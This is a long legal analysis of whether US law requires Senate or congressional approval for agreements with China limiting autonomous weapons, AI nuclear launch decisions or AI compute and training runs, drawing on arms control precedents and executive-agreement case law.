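In February 2023 the State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and issued a revised text that November. More than 50 governments have endorsed it, though China has not. The declaration calls on endorsing governments to test military AI systems, review whether their use would be lawful, train the people who operate them and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. It applies to everything from weapons to administrative software.

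The declaration does not meet two of the conditions for the ban to apply. The State Department presented it as guidelines without legal force, and it lists measures that governments "should" take. Even a binding version would mostly regulate how the armed forces develop and run their systems, and would leave them free to build any weapon that passed the required tests. A strict testing standard could delay a weapon or keep it out of service, but the declaration lets each government decide what testing is adequate.

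The first draft of the declaration also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The November 2023 text left this out, but Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for such control when they met in Lima in November 2024. They signed no agreement, but both governments included the point in their accounts of the meeting. The Lima affirmation is therefore better evidence of a shared position than the Shenzhen understanding, which has no matching sentence in the Chinese account.

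The Biden-Xi statement was a political commitment, but suppose the two presidents had signed a binding agreement with the same words. The limit would probably not be militarily significant enough for the ban to apply, even though it would concern the most powerful weapons the United States has. The country would keep every warhead, missile and bomber, and the president could order a launch exactly as before. It would give up only an automatic launch system, which is a small loss compared with the forces the United States might realistically want to build. Someone who believed that an automatic system would deter a surprise attack could disagree.

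By contrast, a binding agreement to ban autonomous weapons could fall under the law. Suppose a president signs an agreement under which each party "shall not develop, produce or deploy" weapons that select and attack targets without human approval. The word "shall" and a clause on entry into force would make it an obligation. The weapons are US armaments, and the agreement would reduce the permitted number to zero.

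The remaining question would be whether the limits were militarily significant, and the evidence that they would be is strong. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. It also proposed a new command for robotics and autonomous systems, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). It would be difficult to argue that weapons the committee considers important enough for their own command are militarily insignificant. The president would therefore need an Article II treaty or an act of Congress to agree to limit them.

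A narrower agreement might still fall outside the ban. The parties could give up only autonomous weapons designed to attack people and keep those that shoot down missiles or destroy vehicles. If the US armed forces had no plans to build autonomous anti-personnel weapons and little reason to make such plans, the president could argue that the limit did not matter militarily. That argument would weaken as the technology improved, because the United States might come to want the weapons it had given up.

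### Would the 2027 defence bill authorise an agreement?

Congress was considering its own limits on military AI in 2026. If Congress enacts them, a president might claim that it has already authorised an international agreement with the same limits.

The most detailed limits are in the Senate committee's draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the annual law on defence policy. The committee finished its draft on June 10. Liang reports that the text largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted. It would not ban autonomous weapons. It would write into law the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which Directive 3000.09 already uses but has never clearly defined, and would try to give it more content:

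- Human operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene or shut it down, and take manual control if it fails.
- The system must give them enough data to monitor it and keep records of how it selected targets.
- The Pentagon must review and test systems under realistic conditions, and must keep a register of failures and near misses.

The draft's only outright prohibition would bar the Pentagon from using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had also proposed, in a separate bill, keeping AI out of nuclear targeting, but the committee did not adopt that.

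The House Armed Services Committee had approved a shorter version on June 5. It would tell the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind, but leave most of the details to the Pentagon. Both versions were still bills when Liang wrote in the summer of 2026, and she called the Senate provisions' path through Congress uncertain. The executive branch was also reconsidering its own rules. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered that companies supplying AI models accept "any lawful use" of them, and on June 5 Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09.

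Suppose Congress enacts the prohibition on AI launch decisions, and a president then signs a binding agreement with China containing the same rule. The president could point out that both houses had already voted for the substance of the limit. The agreement would require of the armed forces only what American law already required.

Section 2573(b) requires Congress to authorise the action that "would obligate" the country, and a domestic rule for the Pentagon creates no such obligation. Congress could repeal the rule the following year without breaking a promise to anyone. If the president had promised China the same limit, repeal would leave the international obligation in place, and the United States would have to withdraw from the agreement or violate it to change course. Congress does not give up the freedom to change course by voting to restrain the Pentagon, just as it would not by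 voting to pay for dismantling old warheads.

The domestic prohibition would do more to help the president argue that the agreement was not militarily significant. If American law already prevented AI from launching nuclear weapons, and Congress showed no sign of changing its mind, a promise to China would restrict the armed forces very little beyond that. The president could then argue that the ban did not apply, and would not need to find authorisation in the defence bill. The argument would be most persuasive for an agreement that lasted a few years or allowed withdrawal at short notice. A permanent agreement would also restrict future Congresses, which might want something different.

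The bill would barely help a president who wanted to ban autonomous weapons, because the Senate committee wrote its text assuming that the United States will have them. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not require a human decision before every strike, so an agreement that did would be stricter than the bill. A president who signed such an agreement alone could hardly claim that Congress had authorised it. If the bill became law, a court might even treat it as a sign that Congress opposed the agreement, which would weaken any claim that the president had the constitutional authority to make it.

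The Senate draft also requires autonomous systems to comply with "applicable treaties". This would make the Pentagon follow treaties the United States has joined, but it would not give the president power to make new agreements. Congress could authorise one in a single sentence, for example by allowing the president to agree with China that neither country will let AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Liang's account of the two bills mentions no such provision.

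## Would limits on computing power or model training fall under the ban?

Section 2573(b) would cover a limit on compute or training only if it restricted the US armed forces or their weapons in a militarily significant way. A promise to report large training runs would not do that, and a cap that applied only to private companies probably wouldn't either. A cap that also applied to the Defense Department is a much closer case, because the armed forces want the most capable models too.

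Nobody seems to have published a legal analysis that applies the Act to compute or training. Perhaps the closest work is *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe 2026), which proposes that the executive branch get approval from Congress before it uses advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. But that would be a new requirement, and it concerns the government's own use of AI. Whether the existing ban covers promises to other countries about compute has to be worked out from its wording and from how presidents have handled comparable limits.

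### The case against coverage

A chip is designed to do arithmetic quickly, and is not a weapon in any ordinary sense. The same chip can help train a weather forecasting system, a chatbot or a targeting system. Most chips and training runs would also not count as weapons under the OLC's 1978 test of design or intended use. *AI and Arms Control* makes a similar distinction, contrasting landmines and missiles with AI, an "enabling technology" with countless nonmilitary uses.

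American export law also separates chips from weapons. The Commerce Department licenses exports of advanced chips as dual-use goods, while the State Department licenses exports of weapons, which are on a separate munitions list. Some members of Congress want to treat the two more alike. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2. Lawfare reported that the bill would let Congress block exports of advanced chips to adversary nations, under the same kind of oversight it has over arms sales.

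This vote supports a narrow reading of the ban at least as well as a broad one. It could be a sign that Congress has begun to think of chips as arms, but the committee would not have needed a new bill if the law already treated them that way.

The limits would also fall mainly on private companies. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) notes that the most consequential AI capabilities are coming from frontier laboratories (the companies that build the most advanced models) and startups. The ban protects the armed forces and armaments "of the United States", which do not include a company's data centres.

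Private ownership would matter less if the companies made only weapons. An agreement to close every private missile factory would clearly stop the United States from getting new missiles. But missile factories supply the armed forces and a few allies, while the leading AI companies have customers of every kind.

### How far the armed forces rely on commercial models

The argument for covering such limits is that the armed forces get much of their advanced AI from the same few companies as everyone else. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, four developers of frontier models. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, which suggests that the department expected to use them widely.

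That demand led to a dispute with Anthropic, which wanted assurances that the government would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk. O'Keefe reports that a federal judge in California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on March 26, 2026. A California court ruled in August that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The same source reports that an appeals court upheld a parallel designation, made under a different law, in September.

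The government's hard fight over the terms of use strongly suggests that the models were important to it. But it was willing to do without one of the leading suppliers, presumably because it could turn to the others. A cap on training would be harder to get around because it would restrict all the suppliers at once.

David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the Senate Banking Committee in 2026 that AI would drive military affairs as well as economic growth. He also argued that progress in frontier AI increasingly depends on scale, and therefore on access to vast amounts of compute. By his figures, the best chips from the American company Nvidia are five to eight times as powerful as the best from China's Huawei, and the gap could widen to 17 times by 2027. If he is right, an equal cap would restrict the United States more than China, because the United States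 could otherwise train much larger models.

Dodge and Hochberg reject the idea that AI is a class of weapons, but they consider cutting-edge AI essential for fighting wars. They describe the technology used for weapons as "indistinguishable from the technology required for purely economic activity". One example they give is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. They conclude that one private company could now produce the means for cyberattacks on a larger scale than governments can achieve.

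This is better evidence that the armed forces want frontier models than that they depend on them. Most American ships, aircraft and missiles entered service before such models existed and would keep working if nobody trained another one. The argument for coverage is therefore mainly about the forces the United States could build later.

### The cuts in bomb material in 1964

Fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium in nuclear weapons, is probably the closest historical parallel to computing power. It is scarce and expensive to make, and it has civilian uses. Governments have also tried to limit it because they found the weapons themselves too hard to count.

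On April 20, 1964, President Johnson announced that he had "ordered" a further cut in enriched uranium production over four years. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech, he said that this and earlier reductions would lower production by 40 percent for enriched uranium and 20 percent for plutonium. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced Soviet reductions at the same time.

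The American, Soviet and British leaders had arranged the announcements in advance, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's internal history of the Johnson years. There were no inspections, and the Agency doubted that the Soviet Union had kept its promise to stop building two large plutonium reactors.

American officials called this method "mutual example", meaning that each side would act informally in response to the other. They had suggested it in talks about withdrawing troops from Germany, where the Soviet Union had wanted a formal agreement. Johnson also used it for military spending. In January 1965 he wrote to Khrushchev's successor, Alexei Kosygin, that both governments had cut their budgets "without formal agreement" (*Message From President Johnson to Chairman Kosygin*).

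Khrushchev and Johnson described the cuts in bomb material inconsistently. In *Oral Message From Chairman Khrushchev to President Johnson*, Khrushchev called them "parallel statements" but also referred to "the present agreement". He insisted, "This is not a disarmament measure." In *Statement by the President on the Geneva Disarmament Conference*, Johnson (1964) included them that June among "the first steps down the pathway to disarmament".

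Section 33 had no military threshold, so if Johnson had made a binding promise to limit American armaments, the promise would have required approval however small the cuts were. Johnson does not seem to have asked Congress to approve the cuts, and he is not known to have cited any legal authority for the exchange with Khrushchev. Two days after the speech, his advisers told the National Security Council that Congress had generally received the announcement well.

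The simplest explanation is that the announcements created no obligation. The episode therefore supports nonbinding limits on compute but does not settle whether an ingredient of weapons counts as an armament. Johnson could also order the plants to produce less because the government owned them, an advantage that a president dealing with AI would lack.

The United States was also seeking a binding treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons altogether. In a collection of declassified documents, Burr (2010) traces the idea back to President Eisenhower. In 1964 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, warned that the American lead over the Soviet Union in fissile material would shrink after 1965. They thought a halt might then stop being to the country's advantage, especially if the United States decided to build missile defences, which would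 need their own warheads.

The Joint Chiefs evidently thought that limiting an ingredient could have serious military effects. So a president who argued that compute is merely an ingredient would answer only part of the case that the law covers limits on compute.

### The plutonium agreements of 1997 and 2000

The United States and Russia later made two binding agreements about plutonium. The first, which Vice President Al Gore signed in September 1997, replaced the 1994 agreement on production reactors. Each country promised not to restart the reactors it had already shut down, 14 in the United States and 10 in Russia. Russia also promised to stop producing weapons-grade plutonium in its three remaining reactors.

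Under the second agreement, from 2000, each country would dispose of at least 34 metric tons of weapons-grade plutonium and never use it in weapons again. At about four kilograms a warhead, that is enough for 8,500 warheads, more than five times the number that New START later let each country deploy.

President Clinton made both as executive agreements, without sending either to the Senate as a treaty. He is not known to have explained publicly how they were consistent with section 2573(b). Russia's parliament did vote on the 2000 agreement in 2011, after the two governments amended it. Russia suspended its participation in 2016.

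The 2000 plutonium agreement is the best precedent for a president who wants to limit compute alone. Weapons-grade plutonium is much closer to a weapon than a computer chip is, because the government made it for bombs, and some of this plutonium came from dismantled ones. If a president can promise to give up that much plutonium without a vote, a promise about chips might seem an easy case.

But Clinton could have had either of two reasons for thinking he did not need approval. He might have thought that plutonium outside a warhead is not an armament, which would help a president who wanted to limit computing power without approval. Or he might have thought that losing this plutonium made no military difference, since he had already declared more than 34 tons of weapons-grade plutonium surplus to military needs in 1995 and thousands of warheads remained. The second reason would not help a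 president who wanted to cap the training of frontier models, because the armed forces do not regard the next generation of AI as surplus.

The reactor promises are a weak precedent for the same reason. As in 1994, the United States gave up only reactors it had already shut down. American companies, however, are still building data centres rapidly.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention required countries to destroy their chemical weapons, and also to declare certain civilian factories and open those factories to inspectors. Clinton treated it as an Article II treaty, and the Senate consented in April 1997 by 74 to 26. Congress passed a separate law in 1998 to apply the convention to American companies.

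The convention eliminated a whole class of American weapons, so section 2573(b) required approval whether or not it covered the industrial controls. The Senate's vote therefore doesn't show that those controls would have needed approval in a separate agreement. Similarly, if a president combined a compute cap with a ban on autonomous weapons, the weapons ban would probably require a vote on the whole agreement.

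The convention's definition of a chemical weapon, which depends mainly on purpose, is more useful. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ballpoint pen ink and mustard gas. A company may make it for ink, but it counts as a chemical weapon if somebody intends to make it into mustard gas for use in war. The definition resembles the OLC's test and leaves ordinary industry free to operate.

A compute cap works differently because it depends on how much computing power a training run uses. A run above the limit would be illegal whether the developer wanted to cure cancer or attack a power grid. That makes the cap look more like industrial regulation than arms control. The armed forces would also lose access to large models, along with everyone else, unless the agreement exempted them.

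The convention also limits each country to a total of one metric ton of the most dangerous listed chemicals, which it may keep for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment. These chemicals have few uses outside weapons, so the limit does little harm to civilian industry. Advanced chips have far more civilian uses.

### What the 2025 draft agreement would limit

The most detailed proposal for a compute cap comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposed a coalition led by the United States and China. It would classify training runs by the number of floating-point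 operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform:

- Developers could carry out runs below 10²² FLOP without approval or monitoring.
- They would need the coalition's approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.
- The agreement would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

The upper limit is low by recent standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. The agreement would have prohibited both training runs. Developers released those models in 2025 and have since produced much stronger ones.

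The coalition would enforce the limits mainly by tracking chips. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that software is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, but the hardware for training AI comes from a few suppliers.

MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), adds numbers that MIRI describes as best guesses. Governments would have 120 days to move every large group of AI chips into declared facilities, where an international agency would monitor them. A group would count as large if it had more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025. The draft also sets a lower cap of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, the further training of an existing model.

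The threshold of 16 chips makes sense given the training limits. One H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second in the number format MIRI uses, so 16 can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At full speed, they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Somebody with fewer chips would need longer to break the cap in secret.

The treaty text would bind governments as well as companies. Each country would agree "to not conduct training runs above these thresholds" and to stop anyone else in its jurisdiction from doing so. The article on training has no exemption for the armed forces. The agency's Executive Council could allow exceptions by a two-thirds vote, and MIRI mentions safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology as possible reasons.

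Something can be extremely dangerous without being a weapon. MIRI defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", which makes it sound like a weapon of mass destruction, but MIRI's main fear is that nobody could control it. A government would not normally regard something it could not control as part of its arsenal. Under the OLC's test, a superintelligence would count as a weapon if a government set out to build it to defeat an enemy.

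Advocates of AI limits often compare them to arms control. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes the 1991 START treaty as perhaps the closest existing agreement to what its authors have in mind. Such comparisons might embarrass a president who denied that a compute cap was arms control, but they are mostly about how to design and verify an agreement, so they don't establish what Congress meant by "armaments".

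START shows that an exit clause would not be enough to avoid a vote. It was to last 15 years, and either country could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. President George H. W. Bush still submitted it to the Senate as a treaty.

### Four versions of a binding agreement

Suppose a president signs an agreement with China that clearly creates a legal obligation, without asking the Senate or Congress to approve it. Whether the ban applies then depends on what the agreement limits and how much that limit matters to the armed forces.

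| What the agreement requires | Does it limit American forces or armaments? | Is the limit militarily significant? | Does the ban require approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and inspection only | No | There is no limit to measure | No |
| A cap on private companies, with a military exemption | Probably not | Possibly, if the exemption is of little practical use | Probably not |
| A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP that also binds the armed forces | Arguably | Probably, if the cap lasts for years | Probably |
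| A halt to all training of AI models | Yes | Almost certainly | Almost certainly |

The answers for reporting and a complete halt are fairly firm, but the answer for a cap that binds the armed forces depends heavily on what "militarily significant" means.

### Reporting and inspection only

Under this version, each country would tell the other about its large training runs and let inspectors check its data centres. The United States would give up some secrecy but could train any model it liked. The ban would not apply, even if inspectors visited military data centres, because these obligations, like the inspections in earlier arms agreements, would not "reduce or limit" forces or armaments. The Act would still require separate legal authority for the inspections.

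This result holds only if the agreement is limited to reporting and inspection. MIRI's treaty text goes further in its rules for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer would have to submit its training code in advance and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. The agency could refuse permission if it did not get enough access, or order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. If the agency did not respond within 30 days, the run could go ahead, but the agency could extend its review any number of times.

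An international agency that can stop the Pentagon from training a model can limit what the Pentagon builds, even if the agreement describes the procedure as "reporting". A president would have to remove the agency's power to refuse, pause or indefinitely delay military training runs to stay safely outside the ban.

The rules on where to keep chips could cause a similar problem. MIRI suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any large group of chips from an international airport within 12 hours. A warship in the middle of the Pacific with 20 H100s on board would not meet this requirement, so the navy would have to remove some of the chips or change where the ship sailed. That would limit equipment at sea, though perhaps too little to be militarily significant. Telling China how many chips the navy owns would not limit anything.

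Scher and colleagues suggest introducing their agreement in stages. If a separate first agreement covered only reporting, a president could make it without the approval that the ban requires, and then ask the Senate or Congress to approve a cap. But if one binding agreement committed the United States to a cap starting in the agreement's third year, the president would need approval before accepting that commitment.

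### A cap on private companies, with a military exemption

In this version, the United States would promise to stop companies from training models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, but the agreement would exempt models for the armed forces. The agreement would restrict a large industry without obligating the United States to limit its forces or weapons, so the ban probably would not apply. The president would still need some legal power to stop the companies.

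Opponents could argue that the exemption would be worthless. The armed forces can buy a model that a company has trained for more than a billion users, so taxpayers cover only a small part of the cost. If companies had to stop training new models, the Defense Department would need to pay for the chips, electricity and researchers itself. It might decide that this was too expensive, and American forces would go without better models even though the agreement allowed them.

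Still, the ban's wording concerns what the United States is obligated to do. A tax on steel could make warships too expensive to build, but nobody would call it an arms limit. The 1997 reactor agreement is a stronger precedent, because it cut off a source of bomb material without limiting how many bombs the United States could make from the plutonium it already had.

If the exemption covered only training by soldiers and officials on government computers, it might be nearly useless, because the expertise is in private companies. If it also covered work by contractors, the Pentagon could pay OpenAI or Google to train a model for military use. A court or an OLC lawyer would find it much easier to say that this broader exemption left the armed forces unrestricted.

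The exemption would make the agreement harder to negotiate. Each country would suspect the other of moving its largest training runs into military facilities, and inspectors could not easily tell a military model from a civilian one. A president might therefore have to choose between an exemption that helps avoid a vote in Congress and a stricter agreement that China would be more likely to trust.

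### A cap that binds the armed forces too

MIRI's draft belongs in this category. It would bar the Defense Department from training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP or hiring a company to do so. The department could keep its existing models and adapt them to military uses, as long as this post-training stayed under a lower limit.

The president's lawyers would first argue that the agreement does not limit armaments, because a large general-purpose model is not a weapon. They could add that a general rule does not become an arms limit just because the armed forces have to follow it. For instance, a treaty restricting a polluting refrigerant might require the navy to replace the cooling systems on its ships, but Congress can hardly have meant the ban to cover such a treaty.

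One weakness in the comparison with a refrigerant is that the navy could use another coolant and fight just as well, but might have no substitute for a more capable model. The ban covers limits on "the Armed Forces" as well as on armaments. An agreement that directly forbids the armed forces to build something they want for fighting fits those words better than one that only restricts their suppliers. The ban applies only to militarily significant limits, so this reading would not cover trivial rules about equipment.

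The outcome would then depend on that requirement. A president could defend the agreement by arguing that American weapons would keep working, that China would accept the same cap, and that developers would learn to train better models with the same compute. Scher and colleagues themselves expect improved methods to make models trained at the 10²⁴ limit more capable over time.

None of these points is decisive. Equal limits on China would not make the American limits insignificant. MIRI's draft would also restrict research on better training methods, to stop developers from making up for the lost compute. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". A president who signed such an agreement would have difficulty maintaining that it made no significant difference to a military that was counting on that lead.

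A much higher cap, or one that expired sooner, could have a different result. Suppose the limit were 10²⁸ FLOP, ten thousand times as high as MIRI's, and the agreement expired after a year. If no American developer planned a training run that large within the year, the cap would restrict nobody, and the president could reasonably call it militarily insignificant. The same cap might become significant if it lasted a decade, because developers would probably want to exceed it eventually.

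MIRI's proposals would also allow the limits to change after approval. The treaty text would let the agency's director immediately lower a threshold for 30 days in an urgent case. A majority of the 15-member Executive Council could then keep the change in force, even if the United States voted against it. In its 2026 summary, MIRI proposed starting the council with only the United States and China as members, which would give the American government much more control.

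Suppose the Senate consents to a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and the council later lowers it to 10²³. The president could argue that the new limit needs no second vote because the Senate approved the council's power to change the limit when it consented to the treaty. That argument works well for small technical changes, which arms control bodies often make, but is less convincing for a tenfold cut, especially one the United States had voted against. Senators could avoid the dispute by making their consent conditional on a new Senate vote before any large change.

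### A halt to all training

A complete halt would forbid companies and governments to train AI models of any size. It would go beyond MIRI's draft, which does not restrict training runs below 10²² FLOP.

That difference matters because many of the models inside weapons are small. A drone may use one to recognise vehicles, and a missile may use one to tell a ship from a decoy. Engineers have to retrain such models when an enemy changes its equipment or camouflage. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow most of this work, but a complete halt would stop it. Under a halt, the armed forces could keep their existing weapons, but the software would become steadily less useful, and they could not put newly trained models in new weapons.

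A halt that froze the software in every American drone and missile would prevent improvements to the weapons themselves, so the president could no longer say that the agreement restricted only general-purpose technology. It would limit weapons by restricting one of their features, as START II's ban on multiple warheads would have done. The limit would also very likely be militarily significant. The president would therefore need an Article II treaty or an act of Congress.

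A president could try to avoid this by exempting models that run inside weapons. The halt would then affect the armed forces only through general-purpose models, such as those that write code or analyse intelligence. That would remove the easiest argument that the law covers the agreement. But the agreement would still restrict the Pentagon's large models at least as much as a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would, and it would raise the same doubts about what "Armed Forces" and "armaments" mean.

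## If the ban does not apply, could a president make a binding AI agreement alone?

A president could probably make a modest binding agreement on AI alone, such as a promise to warn China about dangerous AI incidents. A binding cap on private training runs is much more doubtful. Section 2573(b) gives presidents no new powers, so an agreement outside the ban still needs authority from the Constitution, a treaty or a statute. The president would also need legal power to make American companies comply, which signing an agreement does not usually provide.

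### Authority to bind the country abroad

Sole executive agreements have the firmest legal basis when they settle financial claims between Americans and foreign governments. In *Medellin v. Texas* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court called these settlements a "narrow set of circumstances". Presidents had made them for more than 200 years with Congress's knowledge, but the Court warned that past practice does not create power by itself. The Congressional Research Service points out that most of the earlier cases were about whether a settlement overrode state law, so the Court did not have to decide how the president and Congress share the power to make agreements.

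In practice, presidents use sole executive agreements much more widely. According to the Congressional Research Service, the State Department has cited the president's Article II powers alone for the agreements that set up the Board of Peace and an investment fund with Ukraine, and for economic agreements with Indo-Pacific countries. No court has ruled on whether those powers were enough.

An agreement to share warnings about AI incidents would fit this practice well, because it would mostly require officials to talk to other officials. A cap on private training runs would regulate business, and the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate and foreign commerce. To agree to such a cap without Congress, the president would have to argue that control of diplomacy includes the power to make promises about matters that Congress controls.

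### What recent trade deals suggest

Presidents have made the same argument about trade, which Congress also controls. It is doubtful that they can make binding trade agreements on their own authority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* (2025). In 1953 a federal appeals court invalidated an executive agreement to keep out foreign potatoes, reasoning that the power to regulate foreign commerce belongs to Congress. The court may not have needed that reasoning, because the president had also ignored Congress's procedure for restricting food imports.

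For decades Congress periodically passed laws that set goals for trade negotiations and promised a quick vote on the results. The last one expired in 2021. In *Democrats won Congress. Now they must win back trade policy*, LeClercq (2026) criticises both the Trump and Biden administrations for acting unilaterally. LeClercq is a law professor who worked on trade negotiations in the first Trump administration.

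Presidents have instead relied on agreements that Congress did not specifically approve. One study cited by the Congressional Research Service found 1,225 of them. Defenders of these agreements make three main arguments, none of which would lend much support to an agreement capping AI training.

**A general statute** gives the US Trade Representative "primary responsibility" for trade policy, and the Biden administration argued that this included the power to make agreements. Critics reply that the statute only divides work among officials. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act has similar wording on negotiations, but it would be a weak basis for an AI agreement, because relying on that Act would make it harder for a president to claim that the ban did not apply.

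**Existing law** may already allow the government to do what an agreement requires. The Obama administration used this argument for a 2011 agreement against counterfeit goods, which it thought it could carry out under existing copyright and trademark laws. Some members of Congress objected that the power to carry out a policy is different from the power to promise it to another country. The argument might support an agreement on chip exports, which the government already regulates, but it could support a cap on domestic AI training only if a law allowed the government to impose one.

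**Congress's silence** can sometimes support a president's claim to a power, but Congress has not been consistently silent about trade. The Biden administration signed a binding trade agreement with Taiwan in 2023 without submitting it to Congress for approval. Congress approved it anyway, in a law declaring that the president "lacks the authority to enter into binding trade agreements" without congressional approval. For AI, there is no long practice of presidents making binding agreements alone that Congress could have accepted by staying silent.

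The Trump administration went further in October 2025, when it signed a trade agreement with Cambodia that USTR's *The United States and Cambodia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* calls "legally binding". Baker Botts, a law firm, pointed out in *U.S. Trade Agreements with Cambodia and Malaysia Break New Ground* that this agreement and a similar one with Malaysia list things the United States "shall" do. They therefore appear to commit the country, not only the current president. Appleton's *Reciprocal in Name Only* reports that Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told senators the administration would not ask Congress to approve its deals unless they changed existing law.

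The American side of the Cambodia deal consisted of concessions on tariffs that President Trump had imposed under an emergency powers law, according to the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent's *US Agreement with Cambodia to Enhance Certainty, Enforcement in Bilateral Trade*. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the law did not authorise tariffs. Malaysia's trade minister then told reporters that his country's deal was "null and void", according to Foreign Policy's *Trump's Southeast Asia Trade Deals Are in Limbo* (2026). China would have reason to worry about an AI agreement that depended on a similarly uncertain presidential power.

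### Why a promise abroad may not bind anyone at home

*Medellín* is the leading case on the difference between an international obligation and a domestic one. Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death for murder, although nobody had told him of his right to contact the Mexican consulate. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to reconsider his case and those of other Mexican prisoners. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply, but Texas refused.

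The Supreme Court agreed that the United States had an international obligation but held that Texas courts did not have to follow the international ruling or Bush's order. The treaties behind the ruling were not "self-executing", meaning they would not become domestic law unless Congress passed a statute to carry them out. The Court described only two ways such an obligation could become domestic law, through a self-executing treaty approved by the Senate or through an act of Congress. Texas executed Medellín in August 2008, so the United States broke its obligation even though the president had wanted to keep it.

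The case concerned state courts, whereas an AI agreement would mainly concern companies. But the Court reasoned that a president can carry out laws and cannot make them, and that reasoning applies to companies too. A president who signed an AI agreement alone would also have less legal support than Bush, who could point to treaties the Senate had approved.

A president's lawyers could reply that some executive agreements have changed private rights, as did the agreement with Iran at issue in *Dames & Moore v. Regan*. But in *Medellín* the Court refused to extend its decisions on claims settlements to a new subject. Companies have no comparable history of accepting limits on their research because a president promised another country those limits.

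The Court did leave presidents free to meet international obligations by other lawful means. It gave the example of a federal agency issuing a rule that complied with the international court's decision in a boundary dispute with Canada. The president's power to enforce an AI agreement would similarly depend on what existing statutes allow.

### Existing powers over chips, data centres and training

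**Export controls** are the strongest of these powers. In January 2026, the Commerce Department used licensing power granted by Congress to set conditions on selling certain advanced chips to China and capped shipments of each chip at half of that chip's American sales (Khawam, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, 2026). A president could probably use the same power to keep chips from countries that refused to join an AI agreement. But export controls generally do not cover an American company that trains a model in the United States on chips it already owns.

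Congress could also take back some of this power. The AI OVERWATCH bill, for example, would require the Commerce Department to deny licences to sell the most advanced chips to China. If it became law, a president could not offer those chips in exchange for Chinese limits on AI.

**Emergency economic powers** come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the law used to impose the tariffs. A president must first declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from outside the United States. The president can then block imports, exports and other transactions, but only if they involve property in which a foreign country or its citizens have an interest.

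This might allow a president to block imports of AI chips, most of which come from Taiwan. That would slow the construction of new data centres but would not affect chips already in the country. It would also hurt companies that did not intend to train a large model.

Using IEEPA to stop a training run in Texas would be much harder. The government could argue that foreigners had an interest in the company's property because it had foreign investors or customers. On that reasoning, a president could control most large American companies during an emergency. The Supreme Court would probably be sceptical. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the tariff case, it refused to read a sweeping power into the words "regulate" and "importation". Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires Congress to speak clearly when it delegates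 a power of great economic and political importance. The other three thought the law's ordinary meaning was enough to decide the case.

**The Defense Production Act** began as a way to mobilise industry for war. It lets the government put defence orders ahead of civilian ones and collect information from companies. Grabow (2026) complains in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have turned it into a general tool for intervening in the economy. The Biden administration used it to require AI developers to report their safety tests (Boak 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). Trump revoked the order behind that requirement in January 2025, but another president could issue a similar one if the necessary powers were still in force. Congress has to renew most of them periodically.

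A president might also try to use the Act to reserve scarce chips for the armed forces, leaving fewer for private AI training. But the Act is meant to help the country produce what it needs for defence, so a court would probably doubt that the Act allowed a president to forbid companies to make something, especially to keep a promise to China.

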